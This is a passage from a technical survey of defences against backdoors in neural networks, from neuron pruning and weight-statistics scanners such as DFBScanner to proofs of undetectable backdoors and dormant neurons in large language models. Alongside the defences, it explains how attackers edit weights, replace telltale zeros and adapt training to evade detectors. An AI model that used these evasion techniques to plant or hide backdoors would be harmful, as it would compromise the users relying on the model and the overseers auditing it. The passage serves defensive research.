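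To remove the backdoor, the defender finds the paths that the suspicious group uses often (more than 50 times in the experiments). The defender then sets to zero the weights that connect the suspicious feature to the first hidden layer on those paths. This needs no retraining. In the modified toy network, it would remove the weight from x3 to h2 but let h2 keep signaling class B, which pruning whole neurons cannot do. Clean inputs may also use some of the deleted weights, which the researchers accept as a necessary trade-off.

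They tested the method on a network that detects cyberattacks. The data came from simulated attacks on a small company and contained about 1.9 million records of network traffic, about 3% of them malicious. The trigger was an unusual value in one or two fields that record packets' time-to-live, a counter that limits how far a packet can travel. It appeared in 1% of the records, and the malicious records with the trigger were labeled "benign".

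With the one-field trigger, 3,233 of the 3,236 triggered records that the analysis grouped fell into a group of their own. With the two-field trigger, 3,143 of 3,573 did, or 88%, and the others joined the normal group. The researchers also noticed that each field stood out less when the trigger used two, so a trigger spread over many fields might be harder to find. Both repairs worked well:

| Trigger | Malicious records | Detected before the repair | Detected after the repair |
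|---|---|---|---|
| One field | without the trigger | 91.3% | 90.9% |
| One field | with the trigger | 5.2% | 90.9% |
| Two fields | without the trigger | 90.9% | 90.9% |
| Two fields | with the trigger | 0% | 90.5% |

These percentages are less precise than they look. They are consistent with a test on about 10,000 records, only 231 of them malicious, so one record changes the result by 0.4 percentage points. The network was also small, with about 10,500 weights, and the same team planted the backdoors and looked for them.

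A more basic limit is that the method needs triggered data. With only clean data, a defender has no unusual group to find. The method also assumes that the attacker poisoned the training data, which Cao and colleagues did not need to do. Even with triggered data, Høyheim and colleagues cannot distinguish a backdoor from strong overfitting or a genuine correlation, so the analyst must know which features should matter.

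### Values before the activation function

Training data containing the trigger may leave traces in the finished model, even though the defender never sees that data. In *Pre-activation Distributions Expose Backdoor Neurons*, Zheng, Tang and colleagues (2022) looked for these traces in each neuron's total before the activation function. ReLU turns every negative total into zero, so two neurons that both output zero may have very different totals.

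An ordinary neuron's totals roughly follow a bell curve that barely changes when the trigger is present, while a backdoor neuron's totals form separate bell curves for clean and triggered inputs. Zheng and colleagues devised one method for defenders who have the poisoned training set and another for those who have only clean data.

The method for the poisoned training set uses entropy, a measure of how spread out a distribution is. Among all distributions with the same variance, the bell curve has the highest entropy, so a mixture of two separate curves has lower entropy. The defender rescales all neurons to the same variance, then prunes those whose entropy is unusually low for their layer. In the tests on small everyday images, the cutoff was three standard deviations below the layer's average.

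The method for clean data relies on batch normalisation, a common training technique that stores the mean and variance of each neuron's totals in the model. If some of the training data contained the trigger, the stored values describe a mixture of clean and triggered inputs. The defender measures the mean m and standard deviation s on clean data and compares them with the stored values M and S:

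mismatch = ln(S/s) + (s² + (m − M)²) ÷ (2S²) − 1/2

The score is zero when the two pairs agree. The defender prunes neurons whose score is unusually high for their layer.

Suppose the toy networks stored such values after training on data in which 10% of the inputs contained the trigger. In the original network, the total inside h3 is −0.5 on every clean input, but its stored mean would be −0.4. For the dead neuron h4, the clean and stored means are both −2. Comparing the two means separates the backdoor neuron from the dead one, which clean activations alone cannot do. In the modified network, h2 has a clean mean of 0, a stored mean of 0.3 and a mismatch of about 0.52, while the other neurons have a mismatch of zero. The defender would find the shared neuron, but pruning it would still remove class B.

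Zheng and colleagues tested seven attacks on small everyday images. The method for clean data, using 500 images, cut average attack success from about 98% to 3.2% and lowered clean accuracy by only 0.4 percentage points. It took less than half a second, and ten images were enough for three of the attacks. On a harder dataset with 200 classes, the method left attack success below 2% for six of the seven attacks. The seventh, whose trigger imitates a reflection, still worked on 23.8% of images. Zheng and colleagues suggest this was because its clean and triggered totals were closer together.

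The main assumption is that the trigger clearly shifts the totals of the backdoor neurons, and Zheng and colleagues state that their methods work only when this holds. They also excluded attacks that edit the weights. Such attacks may leave no mismatch, since the model may never have processed a triggered input during training. The stored values are part of the checkpoint, so a dishonest trainer can change them. Many networks, including most large language models, don't store them.

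### Disturbing the neurons

Wu and Wang (2021), in *Adversarial Neuron Pruning Purifies Backdoored Deep Models*, test how a model reacts to small changes in its neurons. The defender needs the model and a few clean inputs. They multiply each neuron's weights w by 1 + δ and its bias b by 1 + ξ, choosing δ and ξ between −ε and ε to cause as many errors as possible on the clean inputs.

Even without the trigger, the two backdoored image classifiers that Wu and Wang examined made more errors than a clean one under the same limit ε, and most of the wrong answers were the attacker's label. Wu and Wang think this happens because backdoor neurons are nearly silent on clean inputs and a small change can switch them on.

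To repair a model, they give every neuron a mask, a number between 0 and 1 that multiplies its weights. Every mask starts at 1, and training then minimises

α × (error on clean data) + (1 − α) × (error on clean data under the worst changes)

Here α sets the balance between normal accuracy and stability. The defender prunes neurons whose mask falls below 0.2. When Wu and Wang trained the masks without disturbing the neurons, no mask came close to zero and the backdoor survived.

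With 500 clean images, the method reduced average attack success over six attacks from 97.6% to 1.2% and lowered clean accuracy by 1.5 percentage points. Fine-pruning left average attack success at 21.3%. In one case, the method pruned 233 of the network's 4,810 neurons, far fewer than the two thirds of a layer that Liu and colleagues had to remove.

The method assumes that disturbing the model affects backdoor neurons more than others. It also affects clean models, though less, and a very strong disturbance hides the difference. Wu and Wang tested one attack with a large limit on the changes. The attack succeeded 0.5% of the time when they searched for the worst changes in one step, but 31.3% when they used ten steps. The more thorough search made too many ordinary neurons look suspicious.

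*BAN* uses similar disturbances to decide whether a model has a backdoor. Disturbing the neurons alone gave results that varied between runs, so the method also divides the features in the last hidden layer into those the model needs for correct answers and those it doesn't. It then runs the disturbed model on clean inputs using only the second group. If most inputs receive the same label, the defender concludes that the model has a backdoor that targets that label.

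In the main test, which covered five attacks and three types of network, *BAN* detected 290 of 300 backdoored models and flagged none of 60 clean ones. Its average accuracy was 97.2%, compared with 60.6% for the pattern search Neural Cleanse. The lack of false alarms is encouraging, but with only 60 clean models, the true false-alarm rate could still be almost 5%, which would matter if backdoored models are rare.

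The repair step of *BAN* trains the model under these disturbances. Average attack success was 2.2% after this repair, compared with 38.8% after plain fine-tuning, and clean accuracy was about one percentage point lower. The difference was largest for an attack that blends a faint picture into the whole image, which succeeded 4.1% of the time after the repair and almost 100% after plain fine-tuning.

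### Unlearning and recovery

A more drastic disturbance is to make the model forget its normal task. Li, Lyu and colleagues (2023), in *Reconstructive Neuron Pruning for Backdoor Defense*, do this with a few hundred clean images:

1. Train the model to make more errors on the clean images, until its accuracy is no better than guessing.
2. Keep the resulting weights fixed, give each filter a mask that starts at 1, and adjust the masks to recover as much accuracy as possible on the same images.
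3. Return to the original model and prune the filters with the lowest masks, stopping before clean accuracy falls too far.

The clean images contain no trigger, so the first step mostly damages normal behaviour and largely preserves the backdoor. The model then tends to give every image the attacker's label, which reveals the label to the defender. In the second step, the masks of the backdoor filters fall towards zero. A mask near zero switches a filter off, so a simpler explanation may be that these filters hinder recovery. Li and colleagues instead explain that the network reuses them to make up for lost features.

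The second step, recovery, must be less flexible than the first. If the defender can adjust every weight, training reverses the damage and the defender learns little about the backdoor. Adjusting only one number per filter forces the network to recover in a different way.

Across 12 attacks on small everyday images, Li and colleagues' method reduced average attack success from 96.3% to 5.0%, and accuracy on clean images from 93.5% to 92.2%. Wu and Wang's method reduced average attack success to 14.3%. The two methods differed most on an attack that makes the features of triggered images resemble those of clean ones, where attack success was 74.8% after Wu and Wang's method and 1.8% after Li and colleagues'. Li and colleagues also designed two attacks against their own defence. After the defence was applied, these attacks succeeded 13.2% and 18.1% of the time.

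The method works less well when at most 1% of the training data contains the trigger, because the backdoor is then easier to hide among ordinary neurons. It also damages small, efficient networks too much. More clean data can make the result worse. For two attacks with triggers that cover the whole image, clean accuracy fell from nearly 90% to below 30% when the method used 10% of the training data instead of 1% or less.

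### Silent neurons that the stress tests miss

Stress tests on clean data can miss a backdoor neuron that is silent on every clean input, while pruning by average activation would remove it. In the original toy network, the total inside h3 is −0.5 on every clean input. With the limit of 0.4 that Wu and Wang use, changing the bias can only move this total to between −0.7 and −0.3, so h3 stays silent. Changing h3's mask doesn't affect the clean error either, so the gradient for the mask is zero, the mask stays at 1, and the defender keeps the neuron.

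Unlearning doesn't help, because the gradients for a silent neuron are zero whether training is meant to reduce errors or increase them. All three steps therefore leave h3 unchanged. In a deeper network, changes to earlier layers may switch a silent neuron on. But a backdoor path that stays silent throughout would survive both methods, while the 2018 procedure prunes it early. A cautious defender could remove the completely silent neurons first and then run a stress test, accepting that some of the removed neurons may have detected rare features.

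*Robust Backdoor Removal by Reconstructing Trigger-Activated Changes in Latent Representation* avoids this problem by disturbing the features in the last hidden layer instead of the weights. For each class, it calculates the smallest single shift s that would make the model assign every clean input to that class:

minimise ½‖s‖², so that the class has the highest score for every clean input after adding s to its features

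If one class needs an unusually small shift, the defender concludes that the attacker is targeting that class, then fine-tunes the model to give correct answers despite the shift. The method assumes that a trigger changes the features only slightly, since attackers try to make triggers inconspicuous.

In the original toy network, the smallest shift that makes the network classify every clean input as B is about −0.06 for h1, 0.06 for h2, 0.22 for h3 and 0 for h4. The change is largest for h3 because its outgoing weight is 4, even though h3 is silent. But the shift is the same in the modified network, where h3 is dead and the backdoor uses h2. The calculation shows which neurons could change the answer, but a trigger may not be able to affect all of them. With only two classes, the defender also has too few shifts to tell whether one is unusual.

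### Are neurons in backdoored models more active?

Lin and colleagues report that neurons in backdoored models are more active than those in clean models. They measure activity as the size of the gradient for each neuron's weights while the model unlearns clean data, which shows how strongly training acts on the neuron. This does not contradict the claim that backdoor neurons are dormant, because dormancy concerns a neuron's output.

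They also report that the highest average activation was 1.71 in a backdoored model and 0.57 in a clean one. But these figures cover triggered inputs as well as clean ones, so a neuron that is dormant on clean inputs and fires strongly on triggered ones would fit both findings.

A neuron that never activates on clean data has a gradient of zero there, so it cannot be active in Lin and colleagues' sense unless unlearning switches it on. They found that neurons whose weights changed most during unlearning tended to have higher activations on clean inputs too, so the neurons most closely linked to the backdoor in these networks were probably not dormant.

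Lin and colleagues use those weight changes to find backdoor neurons:

change = sum of |weight after unlearning − weight before unlearning|

Neurons that change a lot when a model unlearns clean data also tend to change a lot when it unlearns triggered data. The defender cannot measure the second change, so they use the first instead. They select the 15% of neurons that changed most, set to zero the 70% of those neurons' weights that changed most, and fine-tune the model with a penalty on large gradients. This left an average attack success rate of 2.2% across eight attacks. It worked less well when only 1% of the training data was poisoned, possibly because the backdoor neurons then changed less. A completely silent neuron like h3 would not change at all.

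### How the methods compare

The papers behind these methods all ran tests on the same collection of small everyday images, with similar networks. The table shows the average attack success that each method left:

| Method | Wu and Wang, 6 attacks | Zheng and colleagues, 7 attacks | Li and colleagues, 12 attacks | Lin and colleagues, 8 attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-pruning | 21.3% | 50.5% | 56.5% | 54.7% |
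| Disturbing neurons | 1.2% | 20.7% | 14.3% | 36.5% |
| Mismatch with stored values | not tested | 3.2% | not tested | not tested |
| Unlearning and recovery | not tested | not tested | 5.0% | 29.3% |
| Weight changes during unlearning | not tested | not tested | not tested | 2.2% |

The newest method does best in each column, and methods retested in later papers did much worse there than in the papers that introduced them. Differences between the attacks explain only part of this gap. Against the same blended-picture attack, unlearning and recovery left 0.3% in Li and colleagues' test and 79.7% in Lin and colleagues'. For disturbing neurons, the figures were 0.5% in Wu and Wang's test and 84.9% in Lin and colleagues'. Lin and colleagues gave the defences more clean data, so a shortage of data cannot explain the worse results. Lin and colleagues used a public benchmark's recommended settings,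 and the original researchers may have chosen better ones for their own methods.

A defender has to choose such settings without knowing the trigger. Xu and colleagues point out in *TARE* that the same benchmark, BackdoorBench, chooses the pruning threshold for Wu and Wang's method by measuring attack success on test data, which a real defender cannot do. When they switched to a rule that does not use attack success, the average loss of clean accuracy on models with almost no poisoned training data rose from 2.5 to 6.4 percentage points under one training recipe and from 1.8 to 6.8 under another. The table's figures for the method, including the poor ones, may therefore be too favourable.

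*TARE* also casts doubt on a claim by Lin and colleagues, whose repaired models were on average slightly more accurate than the originals. Two of their eight attacks used training recipes in which the learning rate never fell, so those models were undertrained and easy to improve. Xu and colleagues ran Lin and colleagues' code on almost unpoisoned models trained with one of these recipes. Accuracy rose by 1.1 percentage points, so the gain did not depend on removing a backdoor. When they corrected the learning rate, the defence lowered accuracy by 2.6 points.

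Recent attacks can also leave a method with nothing to prune, which a defender might easily mistake for a sign that the model is clean. In the tests in *Density-aware Sample-specific Attack*, unlearning and recovery stopped every other attack but removed almost no neurons from the model with the new backdoor, leaving attack success at 100% and clean accuracy at 95%. The backdoor was spread across the network, so no filters stood out during recovery.

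Computing demands also limit these tests on larger models. *Purifying Backdoored Large Vision-Language Models by Removing Hijacked Directions* applies Wu and Wang's method only to a small added module, normally with 500 clean examples. For a model with about eight billion parameters, the researchers had to use only 128 examples because the method needed too much computing power.

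## Checking a model file for zero and unusual weights

All the tests so far involve running the model, which takes data and, for large networks, a lot of computing. A defender can also inspect the weights in the checkpoint without running the model. This can be fast enough for a public repository to check every upload. The simplest check is to look for zeros.

### Why some edits leave zeros

Ordinary training rarely produces a weight of exactly zero, because each step changes the weight by a small number with many decimal places, and the result would reach exactly zero only by chance. An attacker who edits weights directly may have a reason to write zeros. A backdoor path is most reliable if only the trigger affects it, but each neuron on the path starts out connected to many other neurons or inputs, and any of these could switch the path on for a clean input or off for a triggered one. The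 surest way to prevent this is to set the weights of those connections to zero.

The attack of Cao and colleagues edits a trained classifier, setting weights to zero so that the first neuron on the backdoor path responds only to the pixels under the trigger and each later one responds only to the path neuron before it. In their small digit network, the trigger covers 16 of the 784 input pixels, so 768 of the first path neuron's incoming weights, or 98%, are zero.

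These zeros are much harder to notice in a count for the whole file. VGG16, another of the attacked networks, has about 14.7 million convolutional weights. By a rough calculation, isolating one filter per layer would set about 33,000 of them, or 0.2%, to zero. The defender should therefore count zeros separately for each neuron.

### The zero-weight check step by step

Cao and colleagues mention only a count of the zeros in the model. A fuller version of the check would compare neurons and look for a path:

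1. For each neuron, divide the number of incoming weights that are exactly zero by the total number of incoming weights. In a convolutional layer, treat each filter as one neuron. Ignore biases, which are zero in many honest networks.
2. Compare each neuron's share of zeros with the median for its layer, and flag neurons far above it.
3. See which connections each flagged neuron still has. If the only one left comes from a flagged neuron in the previous layer, link the two.
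4. Follow the links towards the output. A chain that runs through every layer and strongly raises the score of one class may be a backdoor path.

A chain is much stronger evidence than a high count. Suppose that four consecutive layers of 512 neurons each contain one neuron with a single remaining connection. If those connections were random, the four neurons would form a chain with probability (1/512)³, or about 1 in 134 million.

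The toy networks have only one hidden layer, so the defender can count zeros but cannot look for a chain:

| Neuron | Incoming weights, original network | Zeros | Incoming weights, modified network | Zeros |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| h1 | 1, −1, 0 | 1 of 3 | 1, −1, 0 | 1 of 3 |
| h2 | −1, 1, 0 | 1 of 3 | −1, 1, 3 | 0 of 3 |
| h3 | 0, 0, 1 | 2 of 3 | 1, 1, 0 | 1 of 3 |
| h4 | 1, 1, 0 | 1 of 3 | 1, 1, 0 | 1 of 3 |

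In the original network, the check flags the right neuron, because the backdoor neuron h3 has the most zero weights, with two. But the ordinary neuron h1 also has one, because comparing x1 with x2 does not require x3. An ordinary neuron that only tested whether x2 was large would have two zeros, as many as h3.

In the modified network, the backdoor neuron is h2, the only neuron with no zero weights. The attacker added a connection to a working neuron instead of isolating a new path, so no connections had to be removed.

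### Zeros in honest models

Many honest models contain zeros, for several reasons:

- **Pruning.** The compression method that Guo and colleagues studied sets two of every four neighbouring weights to zero. Every neuron then has about 50% zeros, so one with 98% would still stand out. Other pruning methods remove small weights wherever they occur, which can leave some honest neurons with far more zeros than others.
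- **Quantisation.** This stores weights with fewer digits to save memory, and rounds the smallest to zero. If a layer's weights follow a bell curve and the largest is four standard deviations from the mean, simple rounding to 8 bits turns about 1% of them into zeros. Rounding to 4 bits does the same to about 22%.
- **Padding.** Developers sometimes add rows of zeros to give a layer a size that suits the hardware. These rows usually form a block at the edge of the layer, so they are easy to recognise.
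- **Regularisation.** Some training penalties push weights to exactly zero. Others only make them very small, so a search for exact zeros would not count them.

A defender who knows how the publisher processed the model can allow for these effects. Someone with only the checkpoint has to guess.

### When the attacker replaces the zeros

A backdoor path can work without exact zeros, as long as the other connections are too weak to interfere. Suppose the attacker changes h3's two zero weights in the original toy network to 0.01 and −0.01. On clean inputs, the total inside h3 is now between −0.51 and −0.49, so the neuron stays inactive. With the trigger, the total is at least 0.49, which adds at least 1.96 to the score for B, while the score for A is still at most 1. The backdoor still works, but h3 now has no zero weights and looks less suspicious than h1.

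The defender could instead count weights close to zero, but networks without backdoors also have many small weights. Comparing neurons within a layer may still help. A neuron with hundreds of tiny weights and a few large ones would look odd if its neighbours had weights of all sizes. To pass this comparison too, the attacker would have to replace the zeros with weights of ordinary size, and hundreds of those could add up and activate the backdoor path on clean inputs.

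Cao and colleagues did something similar in the variant they designed to evade a zero count and a search for silent first-layer neurons. They replaced its zeros with small random values, which reduced clean performance by less than 1%.

They reported neither a detection rate nor a false-alarm rate for the zero count, even against the original attack. They tested the variant on only one type of network and one image collection, and did not report comparing the sizes of weights within each neuron. The experiment therefore rules out exact zeros as a dependable sign, but a better weight check might still find the variant.

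Edited weights are much easier to find with a reference model. If the attacker has edited a public model and uploaded the copy, a defender who finds the original can subtract its weights from the copy's. Every edited weight then shows up as a nonzero difference, whether or not the weight itself is zero. This works less well if the publisher has also fine-tuned the model, because fine-tuning changes most of the weights.

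### Average weights in the last layer

Other checks look for weights that are unusually large or unusually distributed. In *Trojan Signatures in DNN Weights* (2021), Fields, Samragh and colleagues examined only the last layer, which combines the network's internal features into one score per class.

They expect the attacker's target class to have an unusually high average weight because of how training changes this layer. The features come from ReLU neurons, so they are never negative. Each training example therefore raises the weights of the class on its label, in proportion to the example's features, and lowers the weights of the other classes. An ordinary class gains weight only from its own examples, but the target class also gains from triggered examples that originally belonged to other classes.

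To test this, they average the last-layer weights for each class and calculate

Q = (largest average − second-largest average) ÷ (largest average − smallest average)

If a network has eight classes and the three averages in the formula are 0.04, 0.01 and −0.02, then Q is 0.03 ÷ 0.06 = 0.5. For eight classes, a value above 0.468 indicates an outlier with 90% confidence, so the defender would flag the model. With two classes, as in the toy networks, Q is always 1, so the test is useless.

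Fields and colleagues tested 174 backdoored and 502 clean image classifiers from the TrojAI programme. When the trigger was a solid-coloured patch, the test missed 2% of the backdoored models and wrongly flagged 3.8% of the clean ones. It did worse when the trigger was a photo filter applied to the whole image. At a false-alarm rate of 9%, the miss rate is 2% in the paper's text but 16.3% in its table. The table is more believable, because its other entries show that reducing the miss rate even to 4.7% raised the false-alarm rate to 44.6%.

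In a separate test on 60 traffic-sign classifiers, the method made no mistakes. But it missed a backdoored model that estimated people's ages. The backdoor had raised the average weight of the target class, as expected, but that average had been unusually low to begin with, so the class still didn't stand out. A defender with the original model for comparison would have noticed the increase.

An attacker who knows the test can also train the model to keep the target's average close to the others. When Fields and colleagues tried this, Q no longer revealed the backdoor. Clean accuracy fell from 97.6% to 95.8% and attack success from 99.1% to 98.3%, which many attackers would accept. The training also shifted many of the target's weights to nearly the same small negative value. A defender could check for this pattern too, although an attacker who expected that check could try to avoid producing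 it.

### Edits that keep weights within the normal range

In *Handcrafted Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, Hong, Carlini and Kurakin (2021) also edited models directly, but kept the new weights within each layer's existing range. They analyzed the parameters statistically and found that a defender would struggle to identify the edited models. Adding random noise to the weights or limiting their size left the backdoors more than 98% effective.

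Some other tests can detect a backdoor even when the weights look normal. Cao and colleagues report that Neural Cleanse, a pattern search, detected all of these handcrafted backdoors in one setting. However, Hong and colleagues cut its detection rate to 10% or less by using larger triggers.

Hong and colleagues believe that no defence can stop every possible backdoor, and compare a neural network to a compiled computer program. A scanner can recognise known malicious code, but no automatic tool can find every new backdoor in an arbitrary program. A network has millions of weights or more, and an attacker can set each one to any value. The comparison is reasonable, but it does not prove their claim. Even if the claim is true, some tests could still catch many attacks, and Hong and colleagues accept that for any single backdoored network, some defence would detect it.

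One proposed alternative is for the trainer to supply a cryptographic proof of having followed the agreed training procedure. This would remove the need to search the finished weights, but it is difficult at present, partly because small random differences in hardware arithmetic make training hard to reproduce exactly.

### Combining many statistics

A defender can also train a classifier on weight statistics from clean and backdoored models, instead of choosing in advance which statistics matter. Reese and colleagues describe such a method from the TrojAI programme. It calculates the mean, spread, extreme values and other properties of the weights in each layer or channel, and the classifier uses them to predict whether a new model has a backdoor.

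The statistics must not depend on the order of the neurons. Swapping two neurons in a layer, along with all their connections, leaves the network's outputs unchanged, so an attacker could use such swaps to confuse a detector that relies on particular weights being in particular places. Averages and extreme values stay the same under these swaps. Methods that use the individual weights can sort them first.

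The results varied widely between the programme's test rounds:

| Type of model | AUC | Cross-entropy |
|---|---|---|
| Malware detection, first round | 0.99 | 0.15 |
| Malware detection, second round | 0.99 | 0.11 |
| Malware detection, third round | 0.72 | 0.97 |
| Reinforcement learning, first round | 0.99 | 0.09 |
| Reinforcement learning, second round | 0.95 | 0.23 |
| Natural language processing | 0.95 | 0.09 |
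| Object detection | 0.75 | 0.64 |

AUC is the chance that a random backdoored model gets a higher suspicion score than a random clean one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. Cross-entropy penalises confident mistakes, and lower is better. A detector that always gave a 50% chance of a backdoor would score 0.69. In the third malware round, the method scored worse than that, so a defender could not have relied on the probabilities it gave, even though it ranked the models better than chance.

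Detection also became less accurate as models grew, when the dataset and type of trigger were kept the same. Reese and colleagues think that a small network needs a few large weight changes to carry a backdoor, while a large one can spread it over many small changes. The spare capacity in which Liu and colleagues hoped to find backdoors therefore makes them harder to detect from weight statistics, because it adds noise that can mask them.

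Reese and colleagues caution that part of the decline may come from training the detector on too few example models. A larger model yields more statistics, so the detector needs more examples to learn from.

### DFBScanner

In *Lightweight and Fast Backdoor Model Detection*, Yu, Fang and colleagues (2026) tested the last-layer average-weight method of Fields and colleagues on 1,200 backdoored and 210 clean image classifiers, with thresholds adjusted for each network and dataset. It detected 64.1% of the backdoored models and wrongly flagged 11.4% of the clean ones. The target class did not always have a higher average weight. In some models its bias was higher instead, and in others only part of its weight distribution had changed.

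Their own tool, DFBScanner, therefore combines several signs:

1. For each class, calculate up to 62 indicators from the weights and biases of the last layer, such as the average weight, the spread and the bias.
2. Average the indicators to get one score per class. The scores for all classes form a profile, s.
3. Compare s with c, the average profile of known clean models:

   similarity = (s · c) ÷ (‖s‖ × ‖c‖)

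4. If the similarity is below a threshold, report a backdoor and name the class with the highest score as the target.

The best version of DFBScanner uses different indicators for each combination of network and dataset. The method needs no images, but Yu and colleagues used 160 clean and 864 backdoored models to choose the indicators and thresholds.

| Test | Backdoored models detected | Clean models flagged |
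|---|---|---|
| Smaller benchmark (1,200 backdoored, 210 clean) | 97.17% | 0.95% |
| Full benchmark (4,320 backdoored, 382 clean) | 97.22% | 4.19% |
| Small everyday images in the full benchmark | 90.16% | 7.14% |

The paper's headline figures, 97.17% detection and 0.95% false alarms, come from the smaller benchmark. That false-alarm rate reflects only two false alarms, so the 4.19% from the full benchmark is probably a better guide. A scan takes about a millisecond on an ordinary processor, so a repository could scan 100,000 models. If one in a thousand had a backdoor, the scan would produce about 97 correct alarms and nearly 4,200 false ones, and the repository would need a slower test to tell them apart.

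DFBScanner also detected all 64 models that Yu and colleagues had backdoored with Cao and colleagues' attack, and it raised no false alarms. The average-weight method detected 33 of them. Yu and colleagues don't state which version of the attack they used, but the standard version strongly raises the target's score in the last layer. Replacing zeros elsewhere in the network would not by itself hide that increase.

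The tool can work without known examples if the defender has many similar models. In three tests, Yu and colleagues mixed 18, 36 and 54 backdoored models with 382 clean ones and looked for models whose profiles differed from the rest. They found 18, 35 and 51 of the backdoored models and flagged at most one clean model in each test. But most of the models were clean, and many had the same design and task. Someone who downloads a single model has no group to compare it with.

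The results were much weaker against two adaptive attacks. In one, a training penalty keeps the weights and biases of all classes similar. In the other, the attacker keeps the last layer of a clean model fixed and trains the backdoor into the earlier layers:

| Attack | Images | Backdoored models detected | Loss of clean accuracy | Loss of attack success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Similar weights | everyday objects | 65.0% | 1.4 points | 2.7 points |
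| Similar weights | traffic signs | 56.7% | 1.2 points | 2.2 points |
| Fixed last layer | everyday objects | 11.7% | 2.7 points | 9.4 points |
| Fixed last layer | traffic signs | 2.5% | 2.3 points | 7.9 points |

With everyday objects, DFBScanner also flagged 6.06% of the clean models, so its 11.7% detection rate against the second attack is not much better than chance.

The modified toy network shows why keeping the last layer fixed hides a backdoor from checks of that layer. Its backdoor depends on the weight of 3 between x3 and h2, which is in the first layer. Setting that weight to zero would remove the backdoor without changing the last layer, so no statistic of the last layer can reveal it. Yu and colleagues suggest inspecting earlier layers in such cases, but those layers have many more weights and no single set of weights for each class, so the tool's indicators would not apply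 to them directly.

### Backdoors that no efficient test can find

A careful attacker may be able to avoid leaving the traces these checks look for. In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022), Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues gave the first proofs that an attacker could in some cases leave no trace that any practical test would find.

One of their results uses digital signatures, a cryptographic method for proving who wrote a message. It applies to a defender who can only query the model, so it does not rule out detection by someone who reads the weights. Another result covers a defender who can read every weight, but only in certain networks with a single layer of random weights. The proof assumes that an honest network's weights come from a known random distribution, which is not true of ordinary trained networks. Both results also assume that no efficient algorithm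 can solve certain mathematical problems.

Choudhary, Patlan and colleagues (2026), in *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters*, extended the second approach to trained image classifiers with many layers. Their proof depends on a problem called sparse PCA. The defender receives a collection of random vectors, each with d numbers, and must decide which of two distributions they came from:

without a hidden direction: y ~ N(0, I)

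with a hidden direction: y ~ N(0, I + θvvᵀ)

In the first case, the vectors vary equally in all directions. In the second, they vary slightly more, by an amount θ, along one direction v, which involves only k of the d numbers. Someone who knows v can measure the variation along it, but with d = 512 and k = 22, anyone else has about 10³⁸ possible sets of k numbers to consider.

Faster methods than trying every choice may exist. The hardness assumption is that, if k is at most about √d and θ is small enough, no efficient algorithm can do noticeably better than guessing as d grows. Researchers have linked this problem to finding a hidden group of fully connected points in a random network, which is widely believed to be hard. No one has proved that either problem is hard.

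In the attack, the backdoor is the hidden direction, which changes a small part of the weights under random noise. The clean model in the proof is the original classifier with only the noise added. Choudhary and colleagues prove that telling the backdoored model from the clean one is at least as hard as sparse PCA, even for a defender who can read all the weights. They also assume that the noise alone does not change the classifier's answers, so a fair detector has to accept the noise-only model as clean.

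This is a much stronger result than evading a list of known defences, but it depends on which clean model is used for comparison. A defender who has the original checkpoint can see that someone has changed the weights and refuse the altered copy, even if they can't tell whether the change includes a backdoor. The proof does not rule out this policy, which would also reject harmless copies with added noise.

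The backdoored classifiers were between 1.5 and 8.5 percentage points less accurate than the originals, and the larger losses might also alert a user who knew the expected accuracy. The proof assumes that noise alone leaves the answers unchanged, so either the backdoor caused the loss or the assumption did not fully hold in those networks. The proof also describes only what happens as layers grow, and doesn't give the chance of detection for a layer of a particular size.

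In the experiments, three detectors that try to reconstruct the trigger had an average advantage of 0.12, meaning they flagged backdoored models only slightly more often than clean ones. The experiments did not include a weight-based tool such as DFBScanner, but the proof implies that it should also fail if the proof's assumptions hold.

The proof also does not cover a monitor that receives triggered inputs while the model is in use, or a defence that removes a backdoor without first detecting it. Choudhary and colleagues recommend more work on removal. They tried fine-tuning, which reduced attack success in some of their classifiers but was not reliable enough to use alone.

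## Dormant neurons and weight audits in large language models

Most of the networks discussed so far use ReLU, but most large language models use smoother functions that almost never output exactly zero, so a defender has to redefine "dormant". A backdoor can also do more damage in these models because many people run them as agents, which carry out commands and edit files on a user's behalf.

### Neurons that never quite switch off

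Two common smooth functions are SiLU and GELU. For a total z,

SiLU(z) = z ÷ (1 + e^(−z))

GELU(z) = z × Φ(z)

Here Φ(z) is the probability that a random number from a standard bell curve is below z. Both functions return almost z when z is large and positive. When z is large and negative, they return almost zero:

| Total z | ReLU | SiLU | GELU |
|---|---|---|---|
| −10 | 0 | −0.0005 | practically 0 |
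| −5 | 0 | −0.033 | −0.000001 |
| −1 | 0 | −0.27 | −0.16 |
| −0.5 | 0 | −0.19 | −0.15 |
| 5 | 5 | 4.97 | 5.00 |

Rounding aside, the output is exactly zero only when z is zero. A search for neurons with zero activation on every clean input will therefore find almost nothing, and a search for small activations can mislead. If the original toy network used SiLU, the average activation size on the four clean inputs from the pruning example would be 0.19 for h3, 0.23 for h2, 0.24 for h4 and 0.27 for h1. The average for h4 would be larger than for h2, even though h4 feeds neither score and h2 feeds one.

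Many language models also have gated neurons, which multiply two numbers:

a = SiLU(g·x) × (u·x)

The lists g and u are two sets of incoming weights, and g acts as a gate. If g·x is strongly negative, the gate is nearly closed and a is close to zero. The neuron then multiplies a by a list of outgoing weights and adds the result to the numbers from which the model predicts the next token. As with the rescaled h1 in the toy network, a tiny activation can still affect the prediction if the outgoing weights are large.

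### Dormancy by effect

Zeng, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *Lazare, veni foras*, a paper from Microsoft, avoid this problem by defining dormancy by a neuron's effect. They silence a set of neurons by forcing their gates to zero, then measure how much the model's predictions change. Their measure is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

KL = sum over tokens t of P(t) × ln(P(t) ÷ Q(t))

P(t) is the probability that the original model gives to t as the next token, and Q(t) is the probability after silencing. KL is zero if P and Q are identical. Suppose there are only two possible tokens, and the original model gives them 90% and 10%. If silencing changes this to 89% and 11%, KL is about 0.0005. If it changes it to 88% and 12%, KL is about 0.002.

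A set of neurons is dormant if silencing it changes the model's output on ordinary text by less than a chosen limit, measured as the average KL divergence over many positions. Zeng and colleagues silenced 128 neurons in the last layer of two untampered models, Qwen3.6-27B and Nemotron-Terminal-8B, and the average KL stayed below 0.001. By Pinsker's inequality, no more than about 2.2% of the probability moved between tokens on average. In the smaller model, the 128 neurons were about 1% of the layer's more than 12,000. It is therefore not unusual for a language model to have a hundred dormant neurons.

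An average KL, like an average activation, can hide rare large values. Zeng and colleagues measured KL at 20,000 positions, where an average of 0.001 could come from a tiny change at every position, or from a KL of 1 at 20 positions and no change at the others.

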